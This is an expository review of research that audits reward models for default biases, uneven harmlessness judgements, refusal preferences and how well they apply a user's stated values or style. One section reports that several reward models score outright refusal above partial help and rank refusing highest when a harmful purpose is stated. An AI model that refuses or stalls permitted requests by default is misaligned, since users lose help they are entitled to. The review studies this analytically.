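Some defaults have little to do with values. Christian and colleagues found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "best thing" prompt, the effect was statistically significant in all ten models. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers also controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then held in only two models for the "best" prompt but in eight for the "worst" prompt. They suspect the effect comes from the base models, which learn to assign high probabilities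 to common words.

For full-length answers, a researcher can estimate how much each feature adds to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression of the form

score = prompt baseline + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + ...

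Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if not. Its coefficient β is how many points higher texts with the feature score than texts without it when the other labels are the same. The prompt baseline accounts for anything the two answers in a pair share.

The researchers applied this method to two versions of a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The developer had trained one version on three datasets and the other on the same three plus Anthropic's comparisons. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first version to 2.09 in the second, on a scale where scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.81 predicts that the more eloquent of two otherwise equal answers will be preferred 69% of the time. Training on preferences about harm greatly increased the reward for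 harmlessness but didn't remove the reward for eloquence.

A coefficient like this doesn't prove that eloquence itself raised the score, since eloquent answers may be better in ways that the labels missed. Revel and colleagues therefore had another language model change the tone but not the meaning of the texts in a random 1% of the pairs. Pairwise accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the answer that people preferred became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. The effect is small, but a user who asks for unsentimental criticism may want an answer whose tone puts it at a slight disadvantage by default.

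The reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, but not all of these were clear mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. The human labels may therefore be noisy, or the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs, and some labels changed when the researchers used a different language model. The audited model had 435 million parameters, far fewer than those in the token audits, so its coefficients are a poor guide to larger reward models.

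### Harmlessness in practice

Reward models apply the standard of harmlessness unevenly. In the comparison with EloEverything, people ranked "Black people" at about 203 out of more than 7,000 items, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The Llama-based model that put "freedom" first gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear in the training data mostly in abusive answers that were rejected, and that reward models therefore learn to penalise the terms as well as the abuse. They could not confirm this, because developers rarely document their data well enough.

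They also searched for sequences of two or three tokens with extreme scores under one Gemma-based model. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring results both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. A term that scores low under opposite questions loses points regardless of what the user asked, as with the prompt-free reward that Mao and colleagues describe. The audit did not test whether this penalty carries over to full-length answers. If it does, it could count against a reply that draws on a user's stated faith simply because the reply names that faith.

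Reward models also differ in how well they judge harmlessness compared with helpfulness. In *RMB* (October 2024), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested 19 scalar and generative reward models on more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote criteria for each prompt from published definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness, then scored the answers against those criteria. In a sample, human annotators agreed with the resulting labels on 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

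Among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, so models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. Eurus-RM-7B chose the better answer in 82% of helpfulness pairs and 69% of harmlessness pairs, while Starling-RM-34B scored 77% and 80%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a conflict between the two goals, because refusing a request is often harmless but unhelpful.

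The published accuracies give only partial support to this conclusion. The benchmark has two kinds of test, one with pairs and one in which a reward model must score the best answer above every other answer on a list. The rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the test and on which models are included:

| Test | Ten highest overall scores | All 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.08 | 0.69 |
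| Best answer from a list | −0.67 | 0.55 |

Across all 19 models, those that judged helpfulness well usually judged harmlessness well too. Picking only the ten models with the highest overall scores can create a negative correlation between the two, because a model that is weak on one can reach the top ten only by being strong on the other. GPT-4o scored over 81% on both kinds of pairs, so a model can judge both well. In harmlessness scenarios involving sex, some models exceeded 70% accuracy and others did worse than chance.

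The conflict between the two goals is easiest to see in how a chatbot refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared users' and reward models' preferences among five responses to a request that might be harmful: refusing outright, refusing with an explanation, redirecting the user to a safer topic, complying partially and complying fully. Partial compliance meant giving general information without usable details and without saying that it was a refusal. The researchers gave each of 480 people in the United States a series of requests, along with a harmless or harmful purpose to imagine having. The participants rated 3,840 responses in all.

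Participants liked full compliance best, even when imagining a harmful purpose. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which reduced positive ratings less than half as much as an outright refusal did.

The researchers then scored the same kinds of responses with five scalar reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals. Several gave outright refusal the highest score when the prompt included a harmful purpose. The reward models also disagreed with one another on a second set of requests that looked harmful. Two ranked full compliance first whatever the purpose, while the others ranked it lower.

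These results show that "harmless" does not specify how a chatbot should refuse, and that reward models often prefer different kinds of refusal than users do. They do not show that the reward models were wrong about safety, since the participants also preferred a chatbot that helped with harmful requests. Penalising deliberately vague answers might also be reasonable.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom used partial compliance, and they attribute this partly to reward models. That link is an inference, because they did not train any language model on the reward models they audited and so could not show whether the reward models' scores caused the behaviour.

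### Default scores and stated purposes

An audit without user information measures the gap between a reward model's default scores, but not how those scores shift when a user states their values. Two reward models with identical default scores for "freedom" and "love" could score them quite differently after a user says that family matters most.

The refusal study scored responses both with and without the user's purpose, and found some evidence that stating a purpose can change the rankings. One request was for classic jokes, with either the harmless purpose of collecting them for a light-hearted book or the harmful purpose of finding ones that could be turned against certain groups. For requests like this, the harmful purpose moved most of the reward models' preference from full or partial compliance to refusal, with or without an explanation. Because a sentence about the user changed their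 rankings, these models were not strictly unconditional scorers.

However, a purpose is different from a value, and here the change went against what the user wanted. The harmful purpose led the reward models to apply their default norm of harmlessness more strictly. A model could respond this way to every sign of danger and still ignore a user who says that religious duty or blunt criticism matters most to her.

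## Controlled experiments: stating the user's values and watching the ranking

A researcher can test whether a reward model applies a user's values by keeping the question and the two answers fixed and changing only the description of the user. Any change in the ranking must then come from the description. Ghate and colleagues designed EVALUESTEER to run this test with values and style preferences.

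### How EVALUESTEER is built

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and trust. Ghate and colleagues started from ten of its questions, which political scientists combine into two scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as faith and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put quality of life first.

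The researchers sorted about 94,000 respondents into four groups by which side of each scale they fell on. The largest group (41%) held traditional and survival values, and the next largest (29%) held secular and self-expression values. The researchers then picked 18 respondents with different combinations of values and turned each one's survey answers into about 200 plain statements, such as "politics is important in my life". The value profiles therefore describe real people, including their inconsistencies.

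The style preferences are artificial. Each user prefers verbose or concise answers, difficult or easy language, a confident or tentative manner, and a warm or cold tone, which makes 16 style profiles. Combining them with the 18 value profiles gives 288 users.

The researchers matched 24 survey questions with prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two answers that reflected opposite stances on the survey question without mentioning the survey. It then rewrote the answers in contrasting styles, such as verbose (218 words on average) and concise (49 words).

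For every user, question and style property, the benchmark has six pairs of answers. In two pairs, the answers take opposite stances in the same style; in two, they differ in both stance and style; and in two, they take the same stance in different styles. The total is 18 × 16 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs.

Ghate and colleagues tested four generative reward models (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two scalar models from the Skywork series, built on Llama and Qwen. They used the models as released, without retraining them on reversal pairs.

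The experiment had eleven conditions. The reward model received no information about the user, only the user's values, only the user's style preferences, or both. When it received both, the prompt included an instruction to put values first, an instruction to put style first, or no guidance. The researchers repeated the five conditions with user information using chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. Scalar models cannot write, so the researchers tested them only in the six conditions without chain of thought.

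### An item about belief in God

One published item pairs the prompt "Should I believe in God?" with a user profile of more than 100 statements. The user has confidence in the police and the United Nations, believes that most people can be trusted, would not like immigrants as neighbours, has carried a weapon for security and might sign a petition. The relevant statement, "God is not important in my life", appears after more than 80 of these. The profile ends with the user's style preferences, which are for detailed, sophisticated, tentative and warm answers.

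Answer A calls belief a personal decision and says that some people find comfort in faith and others find meaning in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophies. Answer B describes faith as a source of purpose, comfort and moral guidance, and adds that the choice is personal. Both answers are verbose, so verbosity doesn't help the reward model choose. The prompt tells the model to put values first, and the correct choice is A.

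The two answers are less opposed than the labels "religious" and "secular" suggest. Both treat belief as a personal matter, and A also speaks well of faith. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that the "misaligned" answer in a pair doesn't always contradict the user's value and may only fit it less well. On abortion, for instance, it may just be more neutral.

On the same question, another user said that God was unimportant, and GPT-4.1-Mini at first chose the answer that affirmed faith. When it reasoned step by step, it chose the secular answer, though its reasoning mentioned that the user accepted only their own religion and thought children should learn religious faith. A person might also hesitate over this profile, but the benchmark counts the secular answer as correct because it uses only the survey response about God.

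On an item about abortion, GPT-4.1-Mini reached the correct answer without citing any statement about abortion. It inferred the user's view from their support for teaching religious faith and their traditional views of the family, while noting that the user also valued freedom. The researchers selected these examples to show reasoning at its best, so the examples do not show how often such inferences succeed.

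### Default leanings

When given no information about the user, the six reward models leaned the same way on five of the ten core survey questions. They favoured answers that gave God little importance, put quality of life ahead of security, and showed little national pride or deference to authority. They differed most on abortion, homosexuality and whether to trust other people.

They also had default styles. Most favoured long, formal answers that were hard to read, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured concise ones.

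Ghate and colleagues report that, despite these leanings, the models were generally only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. A reward model can have a clear default stance and still score about as well for people who reject that stance, if it uses some of the values they state.

### How much the profile changes the score

These reward models' scores depend on the information supplied about the user. In the best case, accuracy rose from 42% with no information to just under 75% with the full profile. Supplying either values or style alone raised it by about 12 points on average across the models.

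The starting accuracy of 42% is odd, because Ghate and colleagues balanced their data and so expected chance performance without context. Any fixed ranking of balanced reversal pairs scores 50%. Style preferences cannot explain the shortfall, because each user who prefers verbose answers is matched by one with the same values who prefers concise answers. The values might explain it, because the 18 respondents need not divide evenly on each question. If 11 of them rejected the stance a reward model ranks higher by default, the model would get 39% of the pairs with opposite stances right and about 43% of all pairs.

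But without a profile, the scalar model built on Qwen scored about 45% for users in all four groups. A model with a secular default should have scored higher for secular users than for traditional ones, so the cause of the low baseline is unclear. If a fair baseline is 50%, the best result is an improvement of 25 points, not 33.

Knowing the highest score possible in each condition makes the accuracies easier to interpret. A judge given only the user's values can get all four pairs with opposite stances right but can do no better than chance on the two pairs that differ only in style, so its expected score is at most (4 + 1) / 6, or 83%.

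A judge given only the style preferences can get those last two pairs right. On the two pairs where the styles match, its accuracy is at chance, or one correct on average. In the two pairs where both stance and style differ, the preferred style comes with the correct stance only once, so it gets one right. Its maximum expected accuracy is therefore (2 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 67%. A judge given both the user's values and style preferences can reach 100% if it puts values first.

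| Information about the user | GPT-4.1-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Skywork-Qwen (scalar) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 61% | 62% | 60% | 67% |
| Values and style, no guidance | 66% | 71% | 63% | 100% |
| Values and style, values first | 67% | 71% | 62% | 100% |
| Values and style, values first, chain of thought | 74% | 70% | – | 100% |

The maximums are valid only if each published accuracy is an average over all six pairs. The generative models' scores come from pairs that vary in verbosity, and the scalar model's scores come from users with traditional and survival values. Small differences in these breakdowns deserve little weight. For three of the four style properties, GPT-4.1-Mini's published accuracies are identical to two decimal places in every condition, which would be unlikely if the researchers had calculated them separately.

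With style preferences alone, all three models come within 7 points of the maximum. They do much worse with values. For the users in the table, Skywork-Qwen scored 45% with no information and 52% with values only, a gain of 7 out of a possible 38 points. It gained 15 of a possible 21 points from the style preferences. The comparison is not quite fair, because the style profile has four statements and the value profile has about 200. Still, it shows that one scalar reward model can apply a user's stated style preferences while making little use of the user's values.

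Generative models with chain of thought did better. When given only the user's stated values, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 67% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63%, against a maximum of 83%.

Chain of thought raised accuracy in the conditions that emphasise values, by 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 2 to 4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. It didn't help when the model received only style preferences. This fits the idea that the hard part is finding and interpreting the right value, since the prompt has the judge start by identifying the relevant parts of the profile.

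Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B did not benefit. Ghate and colleagues had switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning and capped its output at 800 tokens, which they suggest hurt its performance. All six models are small or fast and date from 2025 or earlier, so larger and newer judges may score higher.

### When values and style conflict

Suppose a secular user who likes concise answers has to choose between a long secular answer and a short religious one. One in six of the benchmark's pairs presents a conflict like this. When the prompt gave no guidance on priorities, the reward models chose the answer in the preferred style about 66% of the time and the one with the preferred value about 34% of the time, an average gap of 32.83 percentage points. The gap was widest for Skywork-Qwen, at 46.6 points.

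The user stated both preferences and didn't say which mattered more, so a reward model that picks the concise answer is still following one of them. This result is therefore not evidence that reward models ignore users. The benchmark counts the concise answer as wrong because its rule is that values decide when a pair has no guidance. Style won 66% of the conflicts, so this rule lowers the average model's accuracy by about 11 points in the condition without guidance.

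A better test of whether the reward models follow the user is to tell them to put values first, which should recover those points. The instruction recovered almost none. It raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy from 66.4% to 67.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 70.6% to 71.1%, while Skywork-Qwen's fell from 62.7% to 62.0%. With chain of thought, GPT-4.1-Mini gained a little more, going from 70.8% to 73.5%.

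The models may favour style because the value profile is much longer than the style profile. Ghate and colleagues tested this by giving the models only four value statements, at least one of them relevant, and four style statements. Without guidance, the models still favoured style. Finding one relevant line among eight is easy, so the profile's length can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible reason is that the answers differ more in style than in values. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the two versions of each answer as different in style as possible. For values, they told it to work the user's stance into an ordinary answer, as a short example if necessary. This makes a difference in stance less obvious to a judge than a difference in length.

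The human checks are consistent with this. Three annotators from the research team accepted nearly all of the 200 answers they rated, but they agreed with one another on 98.8% of judgements about style and only 84.4% of judgements about whether an answer represented the intended value. A test with equally obvious differences in values and style would show whether reward models give style more weight.

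### What the near-perfect score means

Ghate and colleagues report a best score of about 75%, compared with more than 99% when the reward model receives only the relevant value and style statements. They conclude that reward models have trouble identifying which parts of a profile matter.

However, GPT-4.1 scored above 99% largely because the researchers kept only conversations that it always judged correctly from the relevant statements. The filter shows that a capable judge can solve the items, but not that the six tested models can. GPT-4.1 is not one of the six, and none of the eleven conditions gives those models only the relevant statements.

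The 25-point gap could therefore have more than one cause. A model may overlook the line about God, fail to apply it even when it stands alone, or weigh it against conflicting statements, such as a wish to teach children religious faith. Running the six models with only the relevant statements would show how often they fail to apply a value that stands alone. Adding irrelevant statements a few at a time would then show how quickly accuracy falls.

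The filter makes the benchmark easier than everyday use, but the long profiles may make it harder, because few users would write 200 statements about themselves before asking a question. EVALUESTEER doesn't measure accuracy when a user says one thing about her values in the message that asks for advice, a case that falls between the full profile and the relevant statements alone.

### Naming the user's demographic group

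Elle tested whether naming a demographic group moves a reward model's scores towards the opinions that group's members hold. The experiments covered seven open reward models, all from 2023, including Starling RM, Ultra RM and three from OpenAssistant.

To measure a reward model's opinions, Elle gave it survey questions with fixed answer choices and scored every choice. A formula called softmax turned the scores into probabilities:

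P(choice ω) = exp(r(q, ω)) / Σ exp(r(q, c))

Here q is the question and the sum runs over all the choices c. Elle then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer. For questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the measure of agreement is

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of choices. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match.

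Suppose a question has four choices, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a group pick them, in that order. If the reward model's probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then W is 1 and the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The main data came from American opinion surveys, with 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model. In a second test with PRISM, for instance, alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models mostly matched the same groups best. On the American surveys, the models' rankings of groups by alignment had an average correlation of 0.67, rising to 0.91 when Elle compared only income groups. The models best matched Southerners with less formal education.

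That finding is hard to reconcile with the secular leanings in EVALUESTEER, although the two projects tested different models and questions. Part of the difference may come from the measure. Doubling all of a reward model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged but makes its softmax probabilities more extreme. In the example above, doubling would change the probabilities to about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% and lower the alignment from 0.67 to 0.56. A reward model with a narrow range of scores will look closer to any group whose members are divided, even if few of them chose the answer it scores highest.

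Elle then used prompts to steer the scores towards the preferences of a target group, and found no evidence that prompting could overcome the models' existing social biases. This finding is relevant to products that put demographic facts in a user profile, but it is weaker evidence about stated values.

A demographic label is weak evidence of what a particular person values. People in the American South disagree about religion, so a reward model may be right to barely change its scores when a user writes "I live in the South." A user who writes "Religious duty comes first for me" leaves much less to guess. Elle's measure compares the model with the whole spread of opinion in a group, whereas a user who states a value wants an answer that fits that value. A prompt could also raise or lower alignment by stretching or compressing the scores, without changing which answer ranks highest.

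Another of Elle's experiments suggests that some of the same reward models can use information in the prompt when it determines the answer. In one example from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, unless an extra sentence says that the Christian confessed. Ultra RM, Starling RM and LLM-Blender RM mostly chose correctly on BBQ. Less capable models tended to favour one kind of answer, such as the stereotyped one or the refusal to guess, whether or not it was correct. A confession is a fact about the case, not a value, so success on BBQ doesn't show that a model would apply a user's priorities.

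### The same answers under different prompts

If naming a group doesn't bring a reward model closer to the group's opinions, the model might be ignoring the label. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They used a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score identical answers under prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male.

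The researchers used prompts for which race and gender should make no difference to the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each version of each prompt. The researchers kept the answers that had no racial or gendered words to swap, and the reward model scored each one under both versions of the prompt. Because the answer was the same, any difference in score came from the prompt.

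On average, an answer scored 0.243 points higher under the prompt with a white person than under the one with a black person, and 0.236 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one. The prompt with a white person received the higher score in 69% of comparisons, and the male prompt did in 74%.

A shift that applies equally to every answer doesn't change the ranking, so Demir and colleagues separated that part of the shift from any part that depended on which prompt the answer was written for. Let c be the constant preference for the white prompt and b the bonus an answer receives under its own prompt. Scores for answers written for the white prompt should then differ by c + b between the two prompts, and scores for answers written for the black prompt by c − b. The average of the two differences is c, and half the gap between them is b.

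| Average difference in score | White minus black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Answers written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Constant preference, c | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Own-prompt bonus, b | 0.089 | 0.146 |

Most of the effect is the same for both answers, so only the bonus can change their ranking. Swapping the prompt changes the gap between an answer written for the man and an answer written for the woman by 2b, or about 0.29 points. If the two answers would otherwise score the same, the predicted preference for the first is 54% under the male prompt and 46% under the female one. For race, the figures are 52% and 48%. Shifts of this average size would reverse the ranking only when the default gap was very small.

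The description of the person therefore affects how the reward model compares answers. Demir and colleagues interpret the bonus as a preference for content tailored to the prompt. Their measurement may understate how strong that preference can be, because the answers contained little tailoring to detect. The language model that wrote them had been fine-tuned only on conversations that never mentioned people, and it responded to the two versions of a prompt in nearly the same way.

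This sensitivity does not help a user who states her values, and in these cases it is a fault, because a person's race should not affect which recipe is better. Demir and colleagues also cite earlier findings that preference models favour answers that match a user's stated views, which is a fault when the user is mistaken about a question of fact. Training a reward model to disregard all such cues would remove both faults, but it could also make the model less responsive to stated values.

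Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each pair of prompts according to whether the demographic detail should matter. Of their 2,582 pairs, they labelled 1,737 as needing the same answer and 379 as needing different answers, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. They accepted either approach for the other 466. They measured the reward model's bonus only on the first group, so the result doesn't show whether the model responds more strongly when the detail is relevant. The same scoring method could test stated values if reversal pairs replaced the cooking instructions and a sentence about the user's priorities replaced race or gender.

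## Benchmarks: whether reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user

Researchers use benchmarks to compare reward models on the same set of answers. In four recent benchmarks, the correct answer is meant to be the one that suits a particular user. Two of them, *Personalized RewardBench* and *RMGAP*, date from 2026. For *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles of 200 fictional users and had annotators choose answers on the users' behalf. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, which uses choices that 854 real people made between chatbots' answers. PersonalRewardBench and Personalized RewardBench are separate benchmarks.

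On every benchmark, even the most accurate reward model often picks the wrong answer from a pair, with the best accuracies ranging from 64% to 80%. Whether these errors show that the models disregard the user depends on what information the models receive and how the researchers decided which answer is correct.

| Benchmark | What the reward model receives | What makes an answer correct | Best accuracy | What a low score means |
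|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Question and two answers, without the user profile | It meets the user's rubric, while the other answer avoids it | 76% | Default norms do not predict what the user wanted |
| *RMGAP* | A prompt that calls for one of four styles, and the answers | A language model wrote the prompt to fit this answer | 70% of pairs, 49% for best of four | The ranking does not follow the request, or the request is unclear |
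| PersonaFeedback, by Tao and colleagues | User profile, question and two answers | Most annotators chose it when putting themselves in the user's place | 80% | The model does not apply the profile, or the two answers suit the user almost equally well |
| PersonalRewardBench, by Ryan and colleagues | Question and two answers, sometimes with the user's past choices or demographic facts | The user chose it | 72% (Chatbot Arena), 64% (PRISM) | Neither default norms nor the information supplied predicts the user's choice |

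### Answers that meet or avoid a user's rubric

Personalized RewardBench takes its questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset in which each question has a rubric of about five points that the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them. The answer that covers them counts as correct.

In the main test, the reward models receive only the question and the two answers. The researchers left out the user profile because standard reward models do not learn to use one in training. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and scored 72.36% on arts and entertainment and 75.51% on society and culture. Across the three domains, GPT-5.1 scored between 65% and 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 67% and 74%. InternLM2-7B, a much smaller scalar model, scored between 66% and 75% and beat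 the 20-billion-parameter version in every domain.

The researchers attribute these scores to an inability to infer and apply a user's criteria, but the models never received those criteria. The 75.94% therefore measures how often default norms pick the answer that the user happened to want, and it does not show that the model disregarded a profile.

Scoring by default norms works fairly well here because Gemini wrote each incorrect answer to miss one user's needs, not to meet another user's. These are therefore not reversal pairs, where a different user would prefer the other answer, and a scorer that ignores the user can exceed 50%. In one item, whose rubric includes communication with a supervisor, the correct answer encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the incorrect one turns to narrow technical matters. Most people with that problem would probably prefer the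 correct answer.

The two answers also differ in general quality. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the difference was largest on the rubric, where correct answers averaged at least 4.84 in every domain and incorrect ones at most 1.49. Correct answers also averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness and harmlessness, against 4.30 to 4.55 for incorrect ones, and scored higher for accuracy and relevance. The researchers conclude that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the user, but a reward model that prefers the more helpful answer would beat chance without any information about the user. Some of the difference in general quality may come from the rating procedure, since the annotators could see the rubric and may have marked an answer down for helpfulness because it missed what the user wanted.

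Writing style may also help models pick the correct answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on how often each answer used common function words, such as "the" and "of". It picked the correct answer 61% to 65% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.1 did on arts questions. Unlike GPT-5.1, the classifier had trained on pairs from the benchmark, so this doesn't show that reward models use the same cue. When another language model paraphrased all the answers, six scalar reward models' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points. That suggests exact wording matters little, although several of the starting accuracies in this check differ from those in the main results.

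### Supplying a profile or a rubric

The researchers also tested the reward models with a user profile containing up to ten of the user's past questions and the user's explanations of what they wanted to know. Adding this raw profile lowered accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to the fact that reward models never see a list of past questions in training.

Because a profile of this kind doesn't state the user's values, the reward model has to infer from past questions what the user would want in the answer to a new question, and many of the past questions may be irrelevant. The result therefore shows that raw history can distract a reward model, which is different from failing to apply a stated value.

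To separate these tasks, the researchers trained a language model, called a planner, on LaMP-QA's training questions. The planner reads the current question and the profile, then writes a rubric of explicit criteria that the user probably has in mind. The reward model receives this rubric instead of the raw profile. With the planner, accuracy largely recovered and was often higher than with no profile at all.

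Gemini 3 Flash did far better when it received the true rubric along with the profile:

| Domain | No user information | Profile and true rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and entertainment | 72.36% | 97.78% |
| Lifestyle and personal development | 75.94% | 99.09% |
| Society and culture | 75.51% | 98.60% |

A gain of more than 23 points in each domain shows that this generative reward model can apply a user's criteria when it receives them as a short list. But the test was easy, because the same model had written one answer to cover the listed points and the other to avoid them, and the correct answers shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the rubric as the incorrect ones did. The researchers did not report results with the true rubric for any scalar model, so the table doesn't show whether scalar models would improve as much.

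The profile, a summary of the user's history, had mixed effects on reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They compared five training methods on two Llama base models, in three domains each. Adding the profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model but in only 5 of 15 for the 3-billion-parameter one. The highest score, 71%, came from a 3-billion-parameter model without the profile.

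### Requests for a particular style

RMGAP puts the user's preference in the prompt, so any reward model has access to it. Its 1,097 items cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety. To build an item, the researchers took an ordinary request, such as one for a definition of armed robbery, and had language models answer it in four contrasting styles, which vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be best.

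In one of the armed-robbery prompts, the user is preparing legal documents and needs a precise, objective definition, so the correct answer is terse and formal. In another, the user has to explain the crime conversationally to teenagers at a safety workshop, so the correct answer is long and casual.

Any two answers in an item form a reversal pair, since each is correct under its own prompt. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which the researchers used to measure consistency, meaning how often a reward model ranks all four answers in the same order under all three phrasings. The best scalar model and the best generative model were almost equally accurate, but they differed greatly in consistency:

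| Model and scoring method | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four answers in text | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scored by its probability of saying that an answer is good | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
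| A scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.17% |

The best models score 20 points above chance on pairs and 24 points above chance at picking the best of four answers, so they respond to what the prompt calls for. The Skywork model's 70% accuracy on reversal pairs means that it correctly reversed its ranking for between 40% and 70% of the pairs of answers. It may have ranked the same answer first under both prompts for up to 60% of the pairs.

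Consistency helps to explain some of the weaker scores. The benchmark includes two language models trained with DPO, whose implicit rewards ranked 54% and 55% of pairs correctly, slightly better than chance. Their consistency was between 55% and 59%, about the same as the Skywork model's. A model that ranked answers at random would rarely produce the same order three times, so these two models seem to have fairly stable rankings that change little with the requested style.

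Qwen3-235B shows the opposite pattern, with high accuracy but unstable rankings. The researchers attribute this to sensitivity to phrasing, but they also shuffled the four answers, so their order may cause some of the instability. The consistency measure is also strict, because a swap between third and fourth place counts as a failure even if the model picks the right answer each time.

Some generative models scored below chance. Llama 3.1 8B got 30% of pairs right when it rated each answer from 1 to 10. This was probably due to ties rather than a preference for the wrong answers. A model that gives whole-number ratings will often rate two answers the same, and RMGAP counts a tie as an error. If 40% of pairs were tied and the model got half of the others right, it would score 30%.

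The best possible score is also hard to know, because the researchers did not report how often a person picks the intended answer from the four. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, other language models checked that each prompt favoured the intended answer, and the researchers inspected 20% of the items by hand. The prompts describe a need without naming the style, so a reward model may fail because it cannot infer the style, not because it disregards a request it has understood. The scores also may not carry over to moral or religious values, since the models that Ghate and colleagues tested in EVALUESTEER applied style preferences more readily than values.

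### Answers for a fictional user

PersonaFeedback more closely resembles a chatbot with saved user information, because the reward model receives an explicit profile, called a persona, with each question. Tao and colleagues expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 fictional ones and used 200 of those for the benchmark. A persona covers demographic facts, personality and preferences, such as diet, travel habits and leisure interests. It mostly describes a person's life and includes few statements about moral values.

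The benchmark has 8,298 questions, each with a pair of answers. Language models generated 4,457 of the questions to suit particular users, and the other 3,841 are general questions that the researchers matched to users. Nine annotators read each user's persona, put themselves in the user's place and chose the answer that was more helpful and better suited to that person. The pairs come in three levels of difficulty. In easy pairs, the answer the annotators rejected is generic or does not fit the user. In medium and hard pairs, the two answers are closer, and the annotators agreed least on the hard ones.

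Tao and colleagues tested seven dedicated reward models and a range of ordinary language models acting as judges. They conclude that reward models do well on general questions but lag behind on user-specific ones:

| Model | User-specific | General | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.1% | 82.3% | 6.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 81.6% | 7.9 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 73.3% | 79.9% | 6.6 |
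| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 72.2% | 79.4% | 7.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 78.3% | 8.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 70.3% | 73.8% | 3.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 57.9% | 72.9% | 15.0 |
| GPT-4.1, as a judge | 77.2% | 83.2% | 6.0 |

Every reward model did worse on user-specific questions, but so did the chat models. The median drop was 7.2 points for the seven reward models and 7.1 points for the ten chat models.

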